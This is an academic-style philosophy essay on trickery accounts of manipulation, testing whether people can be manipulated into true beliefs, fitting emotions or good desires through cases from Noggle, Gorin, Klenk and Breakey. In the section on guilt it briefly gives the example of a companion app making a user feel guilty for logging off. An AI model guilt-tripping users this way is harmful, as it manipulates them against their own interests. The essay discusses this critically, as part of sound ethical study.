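# Can people be manipulated into true beliefs and fitting emotions? An objection to trickery accounts of manipulation

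## What do trickery accounts say, and when is a mental state faulty?

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from other forms of influence, such as rational persuasion and coercion. Examples include guilt trips, emotional blackmail and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on someone else's). Theorists disagree about what these tactics have in common, and some doubt that they have anything in common.

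To deceive people is to lead them into a false belief. On trickery accounts, which build on this idea, to manipulate people is to lead them into any faulty mental state, including a faulty desire, emotion or pattern of attention. The main objection is that a manipulator can apparently also lead people into true beliefs, deserved guilt and sensible desires. How serious this objection is depends on what makes a state faulty, and trickery theorists disagree about that.

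### From deception to trickery

The standard example of manipulation is Shakespeare's *Othello*. Jongepier and Klenk open *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* with it and call it a paradigmatic case. Iago wants Othello to believe, falsely, that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful with Cassio. Iago insinuates, raises suspicions, and steers Othello towards supposed evidence that Iago knows is worthless, such as a misplaced handkerchief that turns up in Cassio's possession. Othello becomes convinced, flies into a jealous rage and murders Desdemona.

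Part of this is deception. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, gives the standard definition of deception as intentionally causing others to hold false beliefs, and Iago does this when he convinces Othello that Desdemona is unfaithful. But Othello's mind has gone wrong in other ways too. He broods on a handkerchief he would normally have given little thought, suspects people who have given him no reason to, and feels a jealousy that nothing in his marriage warrants.

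Deception explains Othello's case tolerably well, since all of this arguably follows from his false belief, but it explains other cases badly. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which gave the trickery account its best-known form, describes an adult who, when he does not get his way, sulks until a friend gives in. The friend already knew that he was upset and has learned nothing false. The paper also retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he took a step towards the door. Before long he was lecturing from the hallway, although the students had told him nothing.

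Noggle proposed that in such cases, as in Iago's, the influencer (the person exerting the influence) tries to lead the target (the person being influenced) astray. Beliefs, desires and emotions each have norms or ideals, and Noggle defines manipulative action as an attempt to make another person's states of mind "fall short of these ideals". He pictures a machine with psychological levers, which the manipulator tries to move away from their ideal settings. Hardly anyone's levers start at the ideal setting, so a footnote specifies that the manipulator tries to make the target fall further short than she already does.

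Noggle's definition covers attempts, so Iago would have acted manipulatively even if Othello had laughed at his hints. Noggle treats acting manipulatively as more basic than being manipulated, whereas the objection from true beliefs and fitting emotions usually concerns successful influence.

### The standards for each kind of state

The first standard for beliefs is truth. A liar tries to get the target to believe something the liar takes to be false, so it follows directly from a trickery account that lying is a form of manipulation.

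Truth is not enough, however, because manipulators can also use true statements, such as accurate red herrings. Noggle therefore adds a standard of relevance for attention. Ideally, people attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to their situation. The "only if" half rules out distracting people with facts that have no bearing on their decision, or burying the facts that matter under others. The "if" half rules out keeping relevant facts from them. Noggle gives the example of a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning that a very high percentage of the money goes on overheads, including large salaries for the people who run it.

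People's desires should match what they themselves think they have most reason to do. Skinner's urge to move towards the door fails this test, assuming his students really did condition him and he had not simply come to think his lectures were clearer from there. Temptation also involves a desire that fails it. If a person knows that she should keep a fast but wants food more than she wants to keep it, her strongest desire conflicts with her own view of what to do. To tempt her is to try to cause that conflict.

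This standard requires only that a desire match the person's own opinion, whether or not the thing desired is worth wanting. A man who longs to ruin his brother, and who sincerely judges that he has most reason to do so, has a desire that meets the standard, although most people would call it bad. One can also hold that a desire is faulty when its object is not worth wanting, but that would add to the 1996 list.

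The first of two standards for emotions is appropriateness, which philosophers also call fittingness. An emotion fits when its object has the feature that the emotion presents it as having, as when someone fears something dangerous. On Noggle's account, the emotion should suit the person's beliefs and wishes, as hope suits someone who thinks a desired outcome is likely, and those beliefs should be true. Othello's jealousy suits his belief, since it is roughly what a husband might feel if the accusation were correct, but the belief is false. The emotion should also be of the right type. In another of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make their friend Peter angry about it. Peter has something to be sad about but nothing to be angry about, so Paul is acting manipulatively even if every fact he mentions is true.

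The second standard for emotions is proportionate salience. Noggle takes from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa the idea that emotions direct attention, as when fear focuses a person on an approaching tornado. An emotion meets the standard when it makes things stand out as much as their importance warrants. Sulking works by upsetting this proportion. Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel chose last time. Now it is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks so that her sympathy will lead her to give his wishes more weight than they should have. He can do this without changing any of her beliefs.

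Another example shows why salience has to be a separate standard. Jill is anxious that her employer may be planning a large lay-off. While she and Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her of the possible lay-off, hoping that the anxiety will make her easier to bully. Jill's worry may be reasonable given the state of her job, but it is faulty here because it influences a decision to which it is irrelevant. So even when a target's emotion seems fitting, a trickery theorist can still ask whether it has too much influence on the decision.

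Noggle can use these standards to distinguish manipulation from more innocent influence, even when the method is the same. Someone who vividly describes starving children so that a listener will give their suffering the weight it morally deserves is playing on the emotions, as Iago does. A therapist who conditions a patient to want what she already thinks she has reason to want is using the technique of Skinner's students. On this view, neither the speaker nor the therapist manipulates, because each is trying to move the other person towards the ideal. Noggle counts this as an advantage over any definition that lists inherently manipulative techniques, and it does match how people ordinarily judge many such cases. The drawback is that if no technique is manipulative in itself, the definition depends entirely on the quality of the state the influencer is trying to produce.

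Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), keeps the ideals for belief, desire and emotion and adds a condition about self-interest. The influencer must directly influence the target so that she falls short of those ideals in ways that typically aren't in her self-interest, or likely aren't in the present context. Barnhill defines successful influence, whereas Noggle defines an attempt. Sunstein objects in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) that some manipulation leaves people better off, as when a salesman manipulates a customer into buying a car that the customer ends up enjoying very much.

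The example is weaker than it looks because Barnhill's condition includes the words "typically" and "likely". The shortfalls that salesmen exploit may usually be bad for buyers, even if this buyer was lucky. The condition is harder to defend when the influence reliably benefits the target, since it then seems to imply that the influence isn't manipulation. In any case, adding a condition can only narrow a definition, so if some people are manipulated into a state with no fault, Barnhill's definition misses them just as Noggle's does.

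On one rival view, manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. On another, it is a kind of pressure that falls short of coercion, which fits nagging and emotional blackmail. Pressure is awkward for trickery accounts because a parent can give in to a nagging teenager without acquiring any false belief or misplaced feeling. Noggle's later Mistake Account covers such cases by counting a choice made against one's better judgement as a mistake in its own right.

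### Whose standards, and standards for what?

Trickery theorists disagree about which standards determine whether a mental state is faulty. Noggle considered objective standards, the target's beliefs about what is ideal for her, and the influencer's beliefs about what is ideal for the target. He chose the last, chiefly to keep manipulation parallel with lying, which depends on what the liar believes. Claudia Mills also holds a version of this influencer-relative trickery account, since on her view manipulators offer reasons they know to be bad. On the objective version, whether a state is faulty doesn't depend on what the influencer thinks of it.

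Suppose, in a case close to one of Noggle's own, that a man sincerely believes the members of some ethnic group are dangerous and frightens his neighbours about them. The neighbours are in no danger, so their fear is unfitting. On the objective version he has manipulated them, because he has led them into a faulty emotion. On the influencer-relative version he has not, because he was trying to give them what he took to be the right emotion. Noggle accepts that verdict. He adds that such a person may well be worse than a manipulator who only pretends to hold racist beliefs, and that racism and manipulativeness are different vices. Many readers will still find it strange that whether the neighbours can complain of manipulation should depend on the man's sincerity.

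The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two writers on the objective side, Sunstein and the philosopher Jason Hanna. Hanna's *Libertarian Paternalism, Manipulation, and the Shaping of Preferences* (2015) holds that at least some manipulation is nonrational influence that makes the target's deliberation worse. The entry also reports Barnhill's view that ordinary usage of "manipulation" is inconsistent on this point. Noggle, who wrote the entry, is himself a party to the dispute.

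Sunstein's view is close to the objective version of the trickery account, but he does not straightforwardly hold it. He writes that the standard is best taken as "objective, not subjective", meaning that it depends on whether someone has in fact sufficiently engaged the chooser's capacity for deliberation, whatever the chooser believes about it. This rules out the target-relative option, but he does not mention the influencer's beliefs here. His definition also concerns insufficient deliberation and does not require that the target end up in a faulty state.

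Some critics use "trickery account" only for the influencer-relative version. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* defines trickery as an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. An argument against this version does not automatically count against the objective version, or vice versa.

The standards also differ in what they apply to. Correctness norms apply to the mental state itself. They require a belief to be true, an emotion to fit its object, and a desire to be for something worth wanting. Process norms apply to how the person came to be in that state, for example whether she reasoned well from good evidence. Klenk uses "process norms" in much this way, for norms about the grounds on which people act, think or feel.

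A belief can meet one kind of norm and violate the other, even when no one has been manipulated. Suppose a traveller believes that her train leaves at nine because a fortune-teller told her so. Her belief happens to be true, but she had no good reason to hold it. Another traveller reasons well from the official timetable but, because of a misprint, falsely believes that the train leaves at ten. Either belief could count as faulty, depending on which norm one applies, so a trickery theorist who accepts both kinds of norm will count more mental states as faulty than one who accepts only the first kind.

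Nearly all of Noggle's 1996 standards apply to the mental state itself, not to how the person came to have it. Truth is a correctness norm, and so is the appropriateness of an emotion. Relevance is harder to classify because it is a standard for what people attend to, but what they attend to also feeds into their reasoning, and Noggle describes red herrings as irrelevant inputs to that reasoning. The standard for desires requires only that a desire agree with the person's own judgement, and a desire can meet or fail that standard however it arose. If Skinner had already thought that he had most reason to lecture from the hallway, his new desire to do so would have met the standard, even though his students had conditioned him into it.

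## Can someone be manipulated into a true belief?

If manipulation always leads people into a faulty state, then nobody can manipulate a person simply by getting her to believe something true. Several philosophers think that this does happen. Directed at the objective version of the trickery account, their objection runs as follows:

1. On the objective version, influence is manipulation only if it leads the target into a faulty state.
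2. In certain cases, the state that the influence produces has nothing wrong with it.
3. The influence in those cases is manipulation.

It follows that the objective version is false. A defender can deny (2) by finding a fault that the critics have missed, or deny (3) by arguing that the cases involve something other than manipulation, such as lying or hypocrisy. Someone who accepts both can still revise (1) so that it no longer requires an actual fault, perhaps requiring only that the influencer tried to produce one. The defender can reply differently to different cases but has to answer each of them, because a single counterexample refutes the view.

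The cases differ in how the influencer regards the belief he is trying to produce. In a lucky case, he thinks the belief is false, but it turns out to be true. In a cynical case, he produces a true belief only because it serves his purpose, and he would have produced a false one if that had worked better. In a benevolent case, he wants the target to believe what he thinks is true, but he uses means that don't give her good reasons to believe it.

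### A lie that turns out to be true

Ben is about to go to the shop. Ana wants him to stay and help her move a wardrobe, so she tells him the shop is shut, although she believes it is open. In fact, the shopkeeper has closed early. Ben believes Ana, stays home and moves the wardrobe.

Ben's belief is true and relevant to his decision, so it passes both of Noggle's tests for beliefs. His decision is also sensible, since there is no point in walking to a closed shop. If we look only at the state Ben is in, premise (2) seems true.

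Most people would also agree that Ana acted manipulatively. She told Ben something she thought was false to get him to do something for her. She would have behaved the same way if the shop had been open, and it would be odd if the shop's hours determined whether she had been manipulative. Noggle similarly notes that a lie is still a lie even if it happens to be true.

However, this intuition is mainly about Ana, and the objection depends on whether Ben was manipulated. We would say that Ana tried to deceive Ben about the shop but failed, because the shop really was shut. Perhaps we should likewise say that she tried to manipulate him and failed.

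That is hard to accept, because Ana got what she wanted by the means she had planned. She didn't produce a false belief, which is the aim of deception, but she did get Ben to stay at home, and the aim of manipulation is usually to get someone to do something. If he finds out later, he can complain that she only said the shop was shut to keep him at home. Replying that it really was shut wouldn't fully answer his complaint. It would partly answer it, because an honest friend who knew the facts would have told him the same thing, and he would have made the same choice.

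So the intuition that Ana acted manipulatively is strong, the intuition that she succeeded in manipulating Ben is weaker, and both rest largely on her intention. A defender could accommodate the case by revising (1) to cover attempts to produce a false belief, but the verdict would then depend on what Ana believed about the shop, which the objective version was supposed to leave out.

Ben may also have gone wrong in other ways, since his belief is true only by luck, as in what philosophers call Gettier cases, and he wrongly assumes that Ana is sincere. Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that misleading people about one's intentions plausibly counts as deceiving them. If so, Ana deceived Ben about her intentions.

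### Good reasons chosen because they work

In cynical cases, the influencer uses the truth on purpose, so no such coincidence is needed. The best-known examples come from Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014). He argues mainly against philosophers who think manipulation always bypasses or subverts the target's capacity to reason. He considers several possible meanings of "subvert" and offers counterexamples to each.

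The last of these readings closely resembles the objective version. On this reading, our rational capacities exist to guide us towards what we really have reason to do, whether or not we are aware of those reasons, and manipulation prevents them from doing so. This standard also does not depend on what the influencer thinks.

Gorin reaches this reading through an example in which James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes in God, and after long reflection he has concluded that without God his life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. James gives him the strongest arguments he can find against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin regards this as manipulation, even though James did nothing to stop Jacques from thinking clearly. But he concedes that Jacques may have been wrong to think that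 suicide was the right response to a meaningless life, and that James exploited this mistake. An objective theorist can therefore still find a fault in the case. To rule out that reply, Gorin needs examples in which the target makes no mistake.

Gorin has a general reason for expecting to find cases of manipulation into true beliefs. Claudia Mills had written that manipulators judge reasons by how well they work, and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one, or better. Gorin points out that people who care only about whether a reason works have no special preference for bad ones. They will use a good reason when it is more likely to move the listener. This is a problem for Mills's own view that manipulators offer bad reasons, and Gorin thinks Noggle's account has a similar problem.

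This shows that manipulators will sometimes offer good reasons, but not that they are manipulating anyone when they do. A shoplifter who pays for his groceries only because a guard is watching hasn't stolen them, even though he otherwise would have. Premise (3) therefore depends on how convincing the individual cases are.

In Gorin's Trust Me case, a man plans to tell a woman a lie in two months. The lie is so outrageous that she may not believe it, so he works to earn her trust. He gives her sensible advice, convinces her of things with sound arguments, makes true claims she can easily check, and criticises other people when they lie. Just before the two months are up, he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie.

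Gorin thinks the man was manipulating her throughout, and that when she made a good choice because of his advice, the choice was partly a product of manipulation. If she found his journal a year later and read about the plan, she could reasonably conclude that he had manipulated her for the whole two months. Yet he had done his best to give her true beliefs and good advice. Gorin argues that she even had good reason to trust him. The only reason not to trust him was the lie he intended to tell, but he was never going to tell it because he would have to leave.

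The intuition is strong here, but it depends heavily on the planned lie. If the journal showed only that he gave good advice because he wanted her to like him, far fewer people would call it manipulation. A con artist may promptly repay several small loans before asking for a large one, and we think of the repayments as part of the con. But if he never asks for the large loan, it is less clear whether he has manipulated the lender or was only preparing to. The woman's trust also probably involved an error, because she presumably thought the man was honest, and he was still dishonest even though he left the country.

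Gorin's other case, Global Warming, doesn't involve a planned lie. Candidate Green is running for President of the United States solely to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she will lose if she makes this the central part of her platform. So she asks polling experts which issues matter most to voters, and decides in advance to adopt whatever policies will help her win, whether or not she supports them. On everything except greenhouse gases, she takes the most popular position and argues for it persuasively. She wins, then aggressively pursues emissions policies that most of her voters oppose.

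So far, an objective theorist could say that Green led the voters into mistaken opinions about the popular policies. Gorin rules this out by stipulating that those policies are also objectively correct. The voters are then right about them, and people who vote for Green because of her platform are responding to good reasons. Gorin still thinks she acted manipulatively, because she chose the platform only because its popularity would let her carry out her unpopular plans on emissions.

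Many readers will agree, but part of their intuition may come from the emissions policies. Green's supporters got these along with the policies they wanted. They didn't want the emissions policies, and they probably had no idea how much those policies mattered to her. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are correct, but he doesn't say whether the emissions policies are. If they are a bad idea, her supporters had a reason to vote against her that they may not have known about. If they are a good idea, her supporters were mistaken to oppose them, though Green didn't cause that mistake.

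Klenk gives a simpler example that avoids this complication. A politician who doesn't care about the environment at all finds that voters care about it a great deal. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. Klenk calls this "hijacking", because the politician gets her way by relying on the proper functioning of the voters' minds. He remarks that if anything is reasonable, it is accepting good arguments for a true conclusion.

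Suppose a second politician gives the same speeches, word for word, and means them. Her audience forms the same beliefs about the environment from the same arguments. If the first politician manipulated her voters and the second did not, the difference must lie in the politicians themselves or in what the voters believe about them. An objective theorist who looks only at the voters' beliefs about the environment has to treat the two audiences alike.

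This makes (2) more secure than in Gorin's cases, but (3) less secure. The politician isn't planning a lie, and she has no unpopular policy planned for after the election. If she keeps her promises, her voters may be disappointed in her motives without feeling that she manipulated them. Klenk says the case seems to be manipulation, but he gives little independent argument for this. He later speaks of the politician's "true disgust" for environmental policies, which changes the example. A politician who is disgusted by the policies she recommends may well abandon them once in office, so her voters could be badly wrong about what they are voting for. If she is merely indifferent, the intuition that she manipulates them rests almost entirely on the thought that she would have argued the other way if the polls had been different, and some people will doubt that this is enough.

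### Withholding a misleading truth

Benevolent influencers care whether the target ends up believing the truth. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey 2023, *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*) discusses people who try to bring this about by leaving something out. In the opening example, a woman with strongly pro-choice views is discussing abortion with a man. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make him wary of her position, but she avoids mentioning them because she thinks that, although true, they would mislead him.

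Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions for it. The persuader must be trying to convince the listener of a particular conclusion, and she must sincerely think it is true and rationally justified. She must know of some accurate information that she suspects the listener would take as important evidence against the conclusion. She must deliberately withhold this information because she worries it would mislead him. Finally, the listener must have no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

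These conditions exclude much ordinary selectivity. A speaker with only ten minutes can present just the arguments she considers most important without manipulating anyone. Leaving out a fact just to keep the discussion on track, without trying to win, isn't manipulation either, and neither is leaving out a fact the listener already knows. Salespeople and politicians often don't meet the last condition, because people expect them to present only one side. The same is true of participants in an openly hostile quarrel.

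The second condition requires only that the persuader believe her conclusion, and she might be wrong. One of these cases is a counterexample to the objective version only if the conclusion is also true. That is controversial in the abortion example, but Breakey also discusses a case from climate science. The philosopher Stephen John has argued that it is sometimes acceptable for scientists to hide how science works from the public. He thinks laypeople have an idealised picture of science, so they start to doubt well-founded conclusions when they learn about normal practices such as selectively excluding data sets. The "climategate" controversy showed how openness can weaken people's belief in global warming. Breakey replies that John is recommending rational manipulation on a large scale. If scientists followed his advice, people would come to believe, correctly, that the planet is warming,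 partly because scientists had secretly withheld true information.

Breakey gives three main reasons for thinking that rational manipulation is generally wrong:

- **Consent.** The listener presumably wants to decide on the basis of everything he would consider relevant, and he hasn't agreed to anything less. The persuader can't tell him what she is doing, because then it would not work.
- **Respect for his reasoning.** She has decided that he can't be trusted to interpret the information correctly, so she relies on her own judgement and leaves him no chance to exercise his.
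- **Control over his own life.** His later choices are less fully his own if they depend on a belief that she arranged for him to have. People also value being able to inquire and make up their minds for themselves.

Breakey accepts that the listener benefits by gaining a true belief. But the listener may give up that belief as soon as he comes across the missing information. He has also lost a chance to correct the error in his thinking that made the information seem dangerous, and if he discovers what the persuader did, he may stop trusting her. The persuader may be overconfident about her conclusion, and by keeping the evidence to herself she avoids hearing objections that might have changed her mind. Breakey thinks good consequences don't usually justify the practice, though very high stakes occasionally might.

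These reasons suggest that the persuader acts wrongly, but an action can be wrong without being manipulative. To show that hers is manipulative, Breakey relies partly on two dictionary definitions. The first, managing or using something skilfully, is too broad because it would cover a good teacher. The second, controlling people by artful, unfair or insidious means, is more useful. It also fits what seems objectionable about the examples, in which the persuader presents her case as complete while secretly deciding what the listener may know. The intuition that this is manipulative is strongest when the listener relies on her to be frank, and it fades as he comes to expect one-sidedness. But a defender of the objective version can easily reply that a person who forms a belief on selectively incomplete evidence may have gone wrong in how he reached it.

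Breakey's persuader at least offers arguments that she thinks are sound, unlike Kelly, the influencer in another of Klenk's examples. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden, who in the example really is the right choice. There is plenty of evidence for this, but because of Bart's views about whom to trust, he can only take in information that supports voting for Donald Trump. Bart is also very fond of donkeys and firmly believes that anyone associated with them should be voted into office. Kelly appeals to this belief, and Bart correctly concludes that Biden is the right candidate.

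Klenk is unsure whether Kelly has manipulated Bart. The donkeys have nothing to do with why Biden is the better choice, and Kelly knows it. But Kelly is also using a conviction Bart already had to help him reach a true conclusion, in what may be the only way available.

Gorin is more confident about a medical case. People often respond differently to the same odds depending on whether they hear them as a chance of survival or a chance of death. A doctor uses this to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that fits her own considered judgements, which she finds difficult because of her depression. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates the patient but does nothing wrong at all, since the patient isn't responding well to reasons at the time and has good reason, from her own point of view, to make the decision. On Noggle's 1996 account, the doctor doesn't manipulate her, for the same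 reason that the therapist who uses conditioning doesn't manipulate his patient.

The benefit to the patient can't settle this disagreement by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that showing that a nudge (a subtle influence meant to improve people's choices) benefits its targets does not end the debate over whether it is wrongfully manipulative. The doctor's conduct looks manipulative because she relies on the wording of the odds to change the patient's mind, even though the wording gives the patient no additional reason to choose either way. But many people will hesitate to call it manipulation, especially if the patient would be grateful on learning what the doctor had done.

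## Can someone be manipulated into a fitting emotion or a good desire?

We can check Ben's belief by finding out whether the shop is shut, but emotions and desires are harder to check. To extend the objection to them, a critic of the objective version needs a case in which someone is manipulated into an emotion or desire that has nothing wrong with it. Identifying such a case requires some account of how emotions and desires go wrong.

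### Fit and what it is not

An emotion fits when its object has the feature that the emotion presents it as having. In *Emotion, Epistemic Assessability, and Double Intentionality*, Magalotti and Kriegel match fear with danger, grief with loss and indignation with injustice. People also praise and criticise emotions on other grounds, which are easy to confuse with fit.

One of these is evidence. A walker who comes across a very realistic rubber snake has good reason to be afraid, although her fear doesn't fit. *On the rationality of emotion regulation* (2021), which uses this example, adds that we would criticise her if she were still afraid of the same rubber snake every day. If someone then replaced it with a real and dangerous one, her fear would fit, but only by accident. Jealousy can also fit by accident. A man who is jealous merely because his partner smiled at a waiter has poor evidence,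 but his partner may still be having an affair.

An emotion can also be useful without being fitting. In *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, Mason imagines an evil demon who will torture you unless you admire something that isn't admirable. Admiring it would be very useful, but your admiration still wouldn't be fitting.

The contrast with morality is more controversial. Yao (2023), in *The good fit*, examines an influential argument by Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who coined the term "moralistic fallacy" for inferring that an emotion doesn't fit from the fact that it would be wrong to feel it. Perhaps a widowed parent ought not to grieve because it will harm the children, but the death is still sad. It may be wrong to be amused by a racist joke, but that doesn't show that the joke isn't funny. Yao finds these examples convincing but thinks they support a narrower conclusion than D'Arms and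 Jacobson draw. On a view like Aristotle's, people have to care about the right things in order to see what deserves anger or fear, so calling an emotion fitting is partly moral praise.

If an emotion were faulty whenever it was wrong to feel, a trickery theorist who disapproved of all anger could find a fault in any case of provoked anger. D'Arms and Jacobson's distinction rules out that argument. Yao's view gives moral criticism of an emotion a little more relevance, since a person who says that nobody decent would be angry about a remark may be making a point about the remark.

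Finally, an emotion can be right in kind but wrong in strength. In Mason's examples, Josephine is only slightly ashamed of something very shameful, and Mike strongly admires someone who is only a little admirable. Mason also argues that an emotion can represent its object accurately and still not fit, though many philosophers think accuracy is enough. Beatrice's guilt correctly presents her offence as very grave, yet she has hardly any motivation to make amends. Mason concludes that her guilt as a whole doesn't fit, because fit also depends on whether the right kind of reasons support what the emotion moves a person to do. This matters for manipulation because manipulators usually provoke emotions to influence what people do.

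### Anger that the politician deserves

Klenk gives the clearest case involving a fitting emotion. A politician who thinks voters are irrational makes sexist remarks to enrage his opponents. They are enraged and say so publicly. The outcry dismays his supporters and some undecided voters, which helps him. Klenk thinks the politician manipulates his opponents, even though it is reasonable to be angry about sexist remarks.

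The opponents' anger seems fitting, because the remarks are sexist whatever the politician's reason for making them, and his reason arguably makes them worse. We can suppose that his opponents are no angrier than the remarks warrant. Their anger damages their cause, which makes it less useful but no less fitting.

An objective theorist could look for a fault elsewhere. According to Mason, indignation aims to make offenders hold themselves accountable, and the opponents may speak out because they expect this to hurt the politician. If so, he is exploiting their mistake about the effects of speaking out. But some of them may realise the outcry will help him and speak out anyway, because they think silence would be worse. These opponents have made no obvious mistake, but because they can see what he is doing, it is also less clear that he has manipulated them.

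On the objective version, the undecided voters are more plausible victims of manipulation than the opponents. If the opponents' anger is deserved, the voters have no good reason to hold it against them, so the voters' dismay probably doesn't fit. The politician would then have manipulated the voters by using his opponents' anger. This explains some of what is wrong with his behaviour, but not the opponents' own complaint that he baited them.

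Perhaps baiting isn't manipulation, because the politician only gave his opponents something to be angry about. A mugger who points a gun at someone causes a fitting emotion too, namely fear, but we don't normally call that manipulation. Noggle also sets aside cases in which one person manoeuvres another into a situation with very few options. He compares this to herding cattle, and manipulation to riding a horse. But the politician's baiting isn't clearly a case of herding, because he leaves his opponents free to ignore him and relies on their anger to make them do what he wants.

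### Guilt over a real wrong

Trickery accounts easily explain most guilt trips. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, guilt trips trick people into feeling inappropriate or excessive guilt. For example, a companion app might make a user feel guilty for logging off, even though he hasn't wronged the app. But some targets of guilt trips have done something wrong.

Suppose Leo promised to come to his sister Nina's graduation but went to a football match instead. A year later, Nina wants to borrow his car, so she brings up the graduation. Leo feels about as guilty as he should, and he lends her the car. Nina seems to have manipulated him.

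An objective theorist can reply that the graduation has nothing to do with the car. Noggle says something similar about Jill, whose anxiety about her job may be reasonable but shouldn't affect where she spends the holidays. Mason's account suggests the same reply. Guilt aims at making amends, and if lending the car does nothing to make up for the graduation, Leo's guilt has moved him to do something it gives him no reason to do. If we change the story so that both regard the loan as a fair way to make up for the graduation, this fault disappears. But then Nina seems to be asking for something she is owed, and it is much less natural to say she manipulated him.

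Guilt can also be about the very act the person is considering, and then it can't be irrelevant. The Encyclopedia lists making someone feel guilty for preferring a certain option among its manipulative tactics, but adds that this may not be manipulative if the option is seriously immoral.

The doubt is reasonable, and it seems to remain so even if the influencer's motives are selfish. Suppose a woman is about to drive home drunk. A friend makes her feel guilty by describing the people she might hit, but only because he wants someone to share a taxi with. Most people would hesitate to say that he manipulated her. If a selfish motive were enough to make it manipulative to provoke deserved guilt, this should be a clear case.

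However, the high stakes may be affecting our judgement. Suppose instead that she is about to break a promise to go to a birthday party. Her friend wants a lift there, so he dwells on how hurt the host will be. What he says is true, and her guilt is mild and deserved, but here the phrase "guilt trip" comes to mind more readily. So we may hesitate about the drunk driver partly because we are reluctant to use a disapproving word for something that needed doing. I don't put much weight on either intuition.

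### False stories and starving children

A father wants his daughter to stay away from a flooded quarry with crumbling edges. He doubts she will take the edges seriously, so he tells her a vicious dog lives there. She becomes afraid of the quarry, which really is dangerous.

Whether the daughter's fear fits depends on what she is afraid of. As Magalotti and Kriegel point out, people can fear a thing, such as a snake, or fear that something will happen, such as the snake hurting them. Her fear of the quarry fits, but her fear that the dog will attack her does not. Her fear is faulty either way on Noggle's 1996 account, which requires the beliefs behind an emotion to be true.

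This is a weak counterexample, whichever description we choose. The father has given his daughter a false belief about a dog, which is already a faulty state on the objective version. The critic's case would be slightly stronger if the daughter later forgot about the dog but remained afraid of the quarry. She would then have a fitting fear and no false belief, but her father would still have used a false belief to produce the fear.

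In Noggle's example, a speaker makes a listener sad by describing starving children. This involves no false belief, and Noggle calls it "non-rational counselling". He grants that counsellors can behave badly in other ways, by being pushy or cruel, or by failing to respect a person's right to reject their advice.

Unlike the father, the speaker tells the truth, and unlike in Nina's case, the sadness is about what the listener is deciding. The comparison with Klenk's politician is more complicated, because his opponents' anger also responds to something real. The main difference is that the speaker wants the listener to act on the children's behalf, whereas the politician wants his opponents to defeat their own purpose.

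We can remove that difference by imagining a fundraiser who doesn't care about the children and gives the same description to earn a commission. The listener's sadness is just as fitting, and her money does just as much good. The objective version implies that neither listener was manipulated. This seems fairly easy to accept, since the listener gave money because children were starving, even if the fundraiser may be a hypocrite.

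### Good for whom, and by whose lights?

A desire could be good because it is for something worth wanting, or because it matches the person's own judgement about what to do. A defender of the objective version can use either standard, since neither depends on what the influencer thinks, but a desire often meets one standard and not the other.

Klenk describes a school cafeteria manager who knows that people eat more of the food he puts in certain places, and who puts healthy food there. Klenk thinks this is arguably manipulation, although the manager is trying to benefit the students. Suppose two students take the salad because of where it is. One has been meaning to eat better. The other has thought about it and decided that lunch is the one meal where she will eat what she likes. If healthy food is worth wanting, both students now have a good desire. If a desire has to match the person's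 own judgement, the second student's desire is faulty, and the manager has manipulated only her.

Some defenders of nudges would say that the manager has manipulated neither of them, since he has to put something at eye level. The Encyclopedia answers with a story about a crowded subway train. The passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door on purpose. The story shows that the manager can't excuse himself merely by saying that the food had to go somewhere, but it doesn't show that he is manipulating anyone.

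*Manipulation and the Affective Realm of Social Media* (Fischer 2022) defines manipulation as making an option seem pleasant or unpleasant, so that people are more likely to choose or avoid it while remaining at least minimally free. The resulting desire need not be faulty. Deception and bad consequences can make the influence stronger, but neither is necessary. A manager who made the salad look delicious would therefore be manipulating both students. But Noggle's speaker would apparently be manipulating people too, if the description of the children makes it unpleasant to refuse. Fischer, who doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, can accept this, but the account then loses the distinction Noggle was trying to draw between manipulation and counselling.

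Two of Gorin's medical cases are useful to compare because both doctors use the same technique. In the first, discussed above, a doctor words the odds to help a depressed patient reach a decision that fits her own considered judgements. Gorin says that the wording stands in for the patient's rational capacities while her depression interferes with them. In the second, Ms Jackson is ninety and has perhaps six months to live. She insists on an expensive treatment for a minor ailment because she believes that nothing that might improve her health is futile. Her doctor thinks that the treatment should go to someone who will live to benefit from it. He tells her that 10 percent of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90 percent do, and she turns it down.

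Ms Jackson's doctor seems to manipulate her even if he is right about who should get the treatment, because he gets her to act against her own values by exploiting a quirk in how people respond to numbers. But if a good desire is one for something worth wanting, he hasn't manipulated her, since she has come to want what is arguably the best outcome. On the other standard, her desire is faulty because it conflicts with her values, which is more plausible.

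Now suppose that the depressed patient's considered judgement is foolish, and that she has long wanted to refuse a treatment that would do her much good. If the doctor helps her refuse it, her desire ends up matching her judgement but isn't for anything worth wanting, so the two standards conflict again, this time in the opposite direction.

A person's "own judgement" is also ambiguous. Once Ms Jackson has heard the figure, she sincerely judges that the treatment is too risky, so her desire to avoid it matches what she thinks then. Noggle's 1996 standard mentions only what people believe they have most reason to do. A defender has to appeal to her longer-standing values to fault her desire, or else say that the fault is in her belief about the risk.

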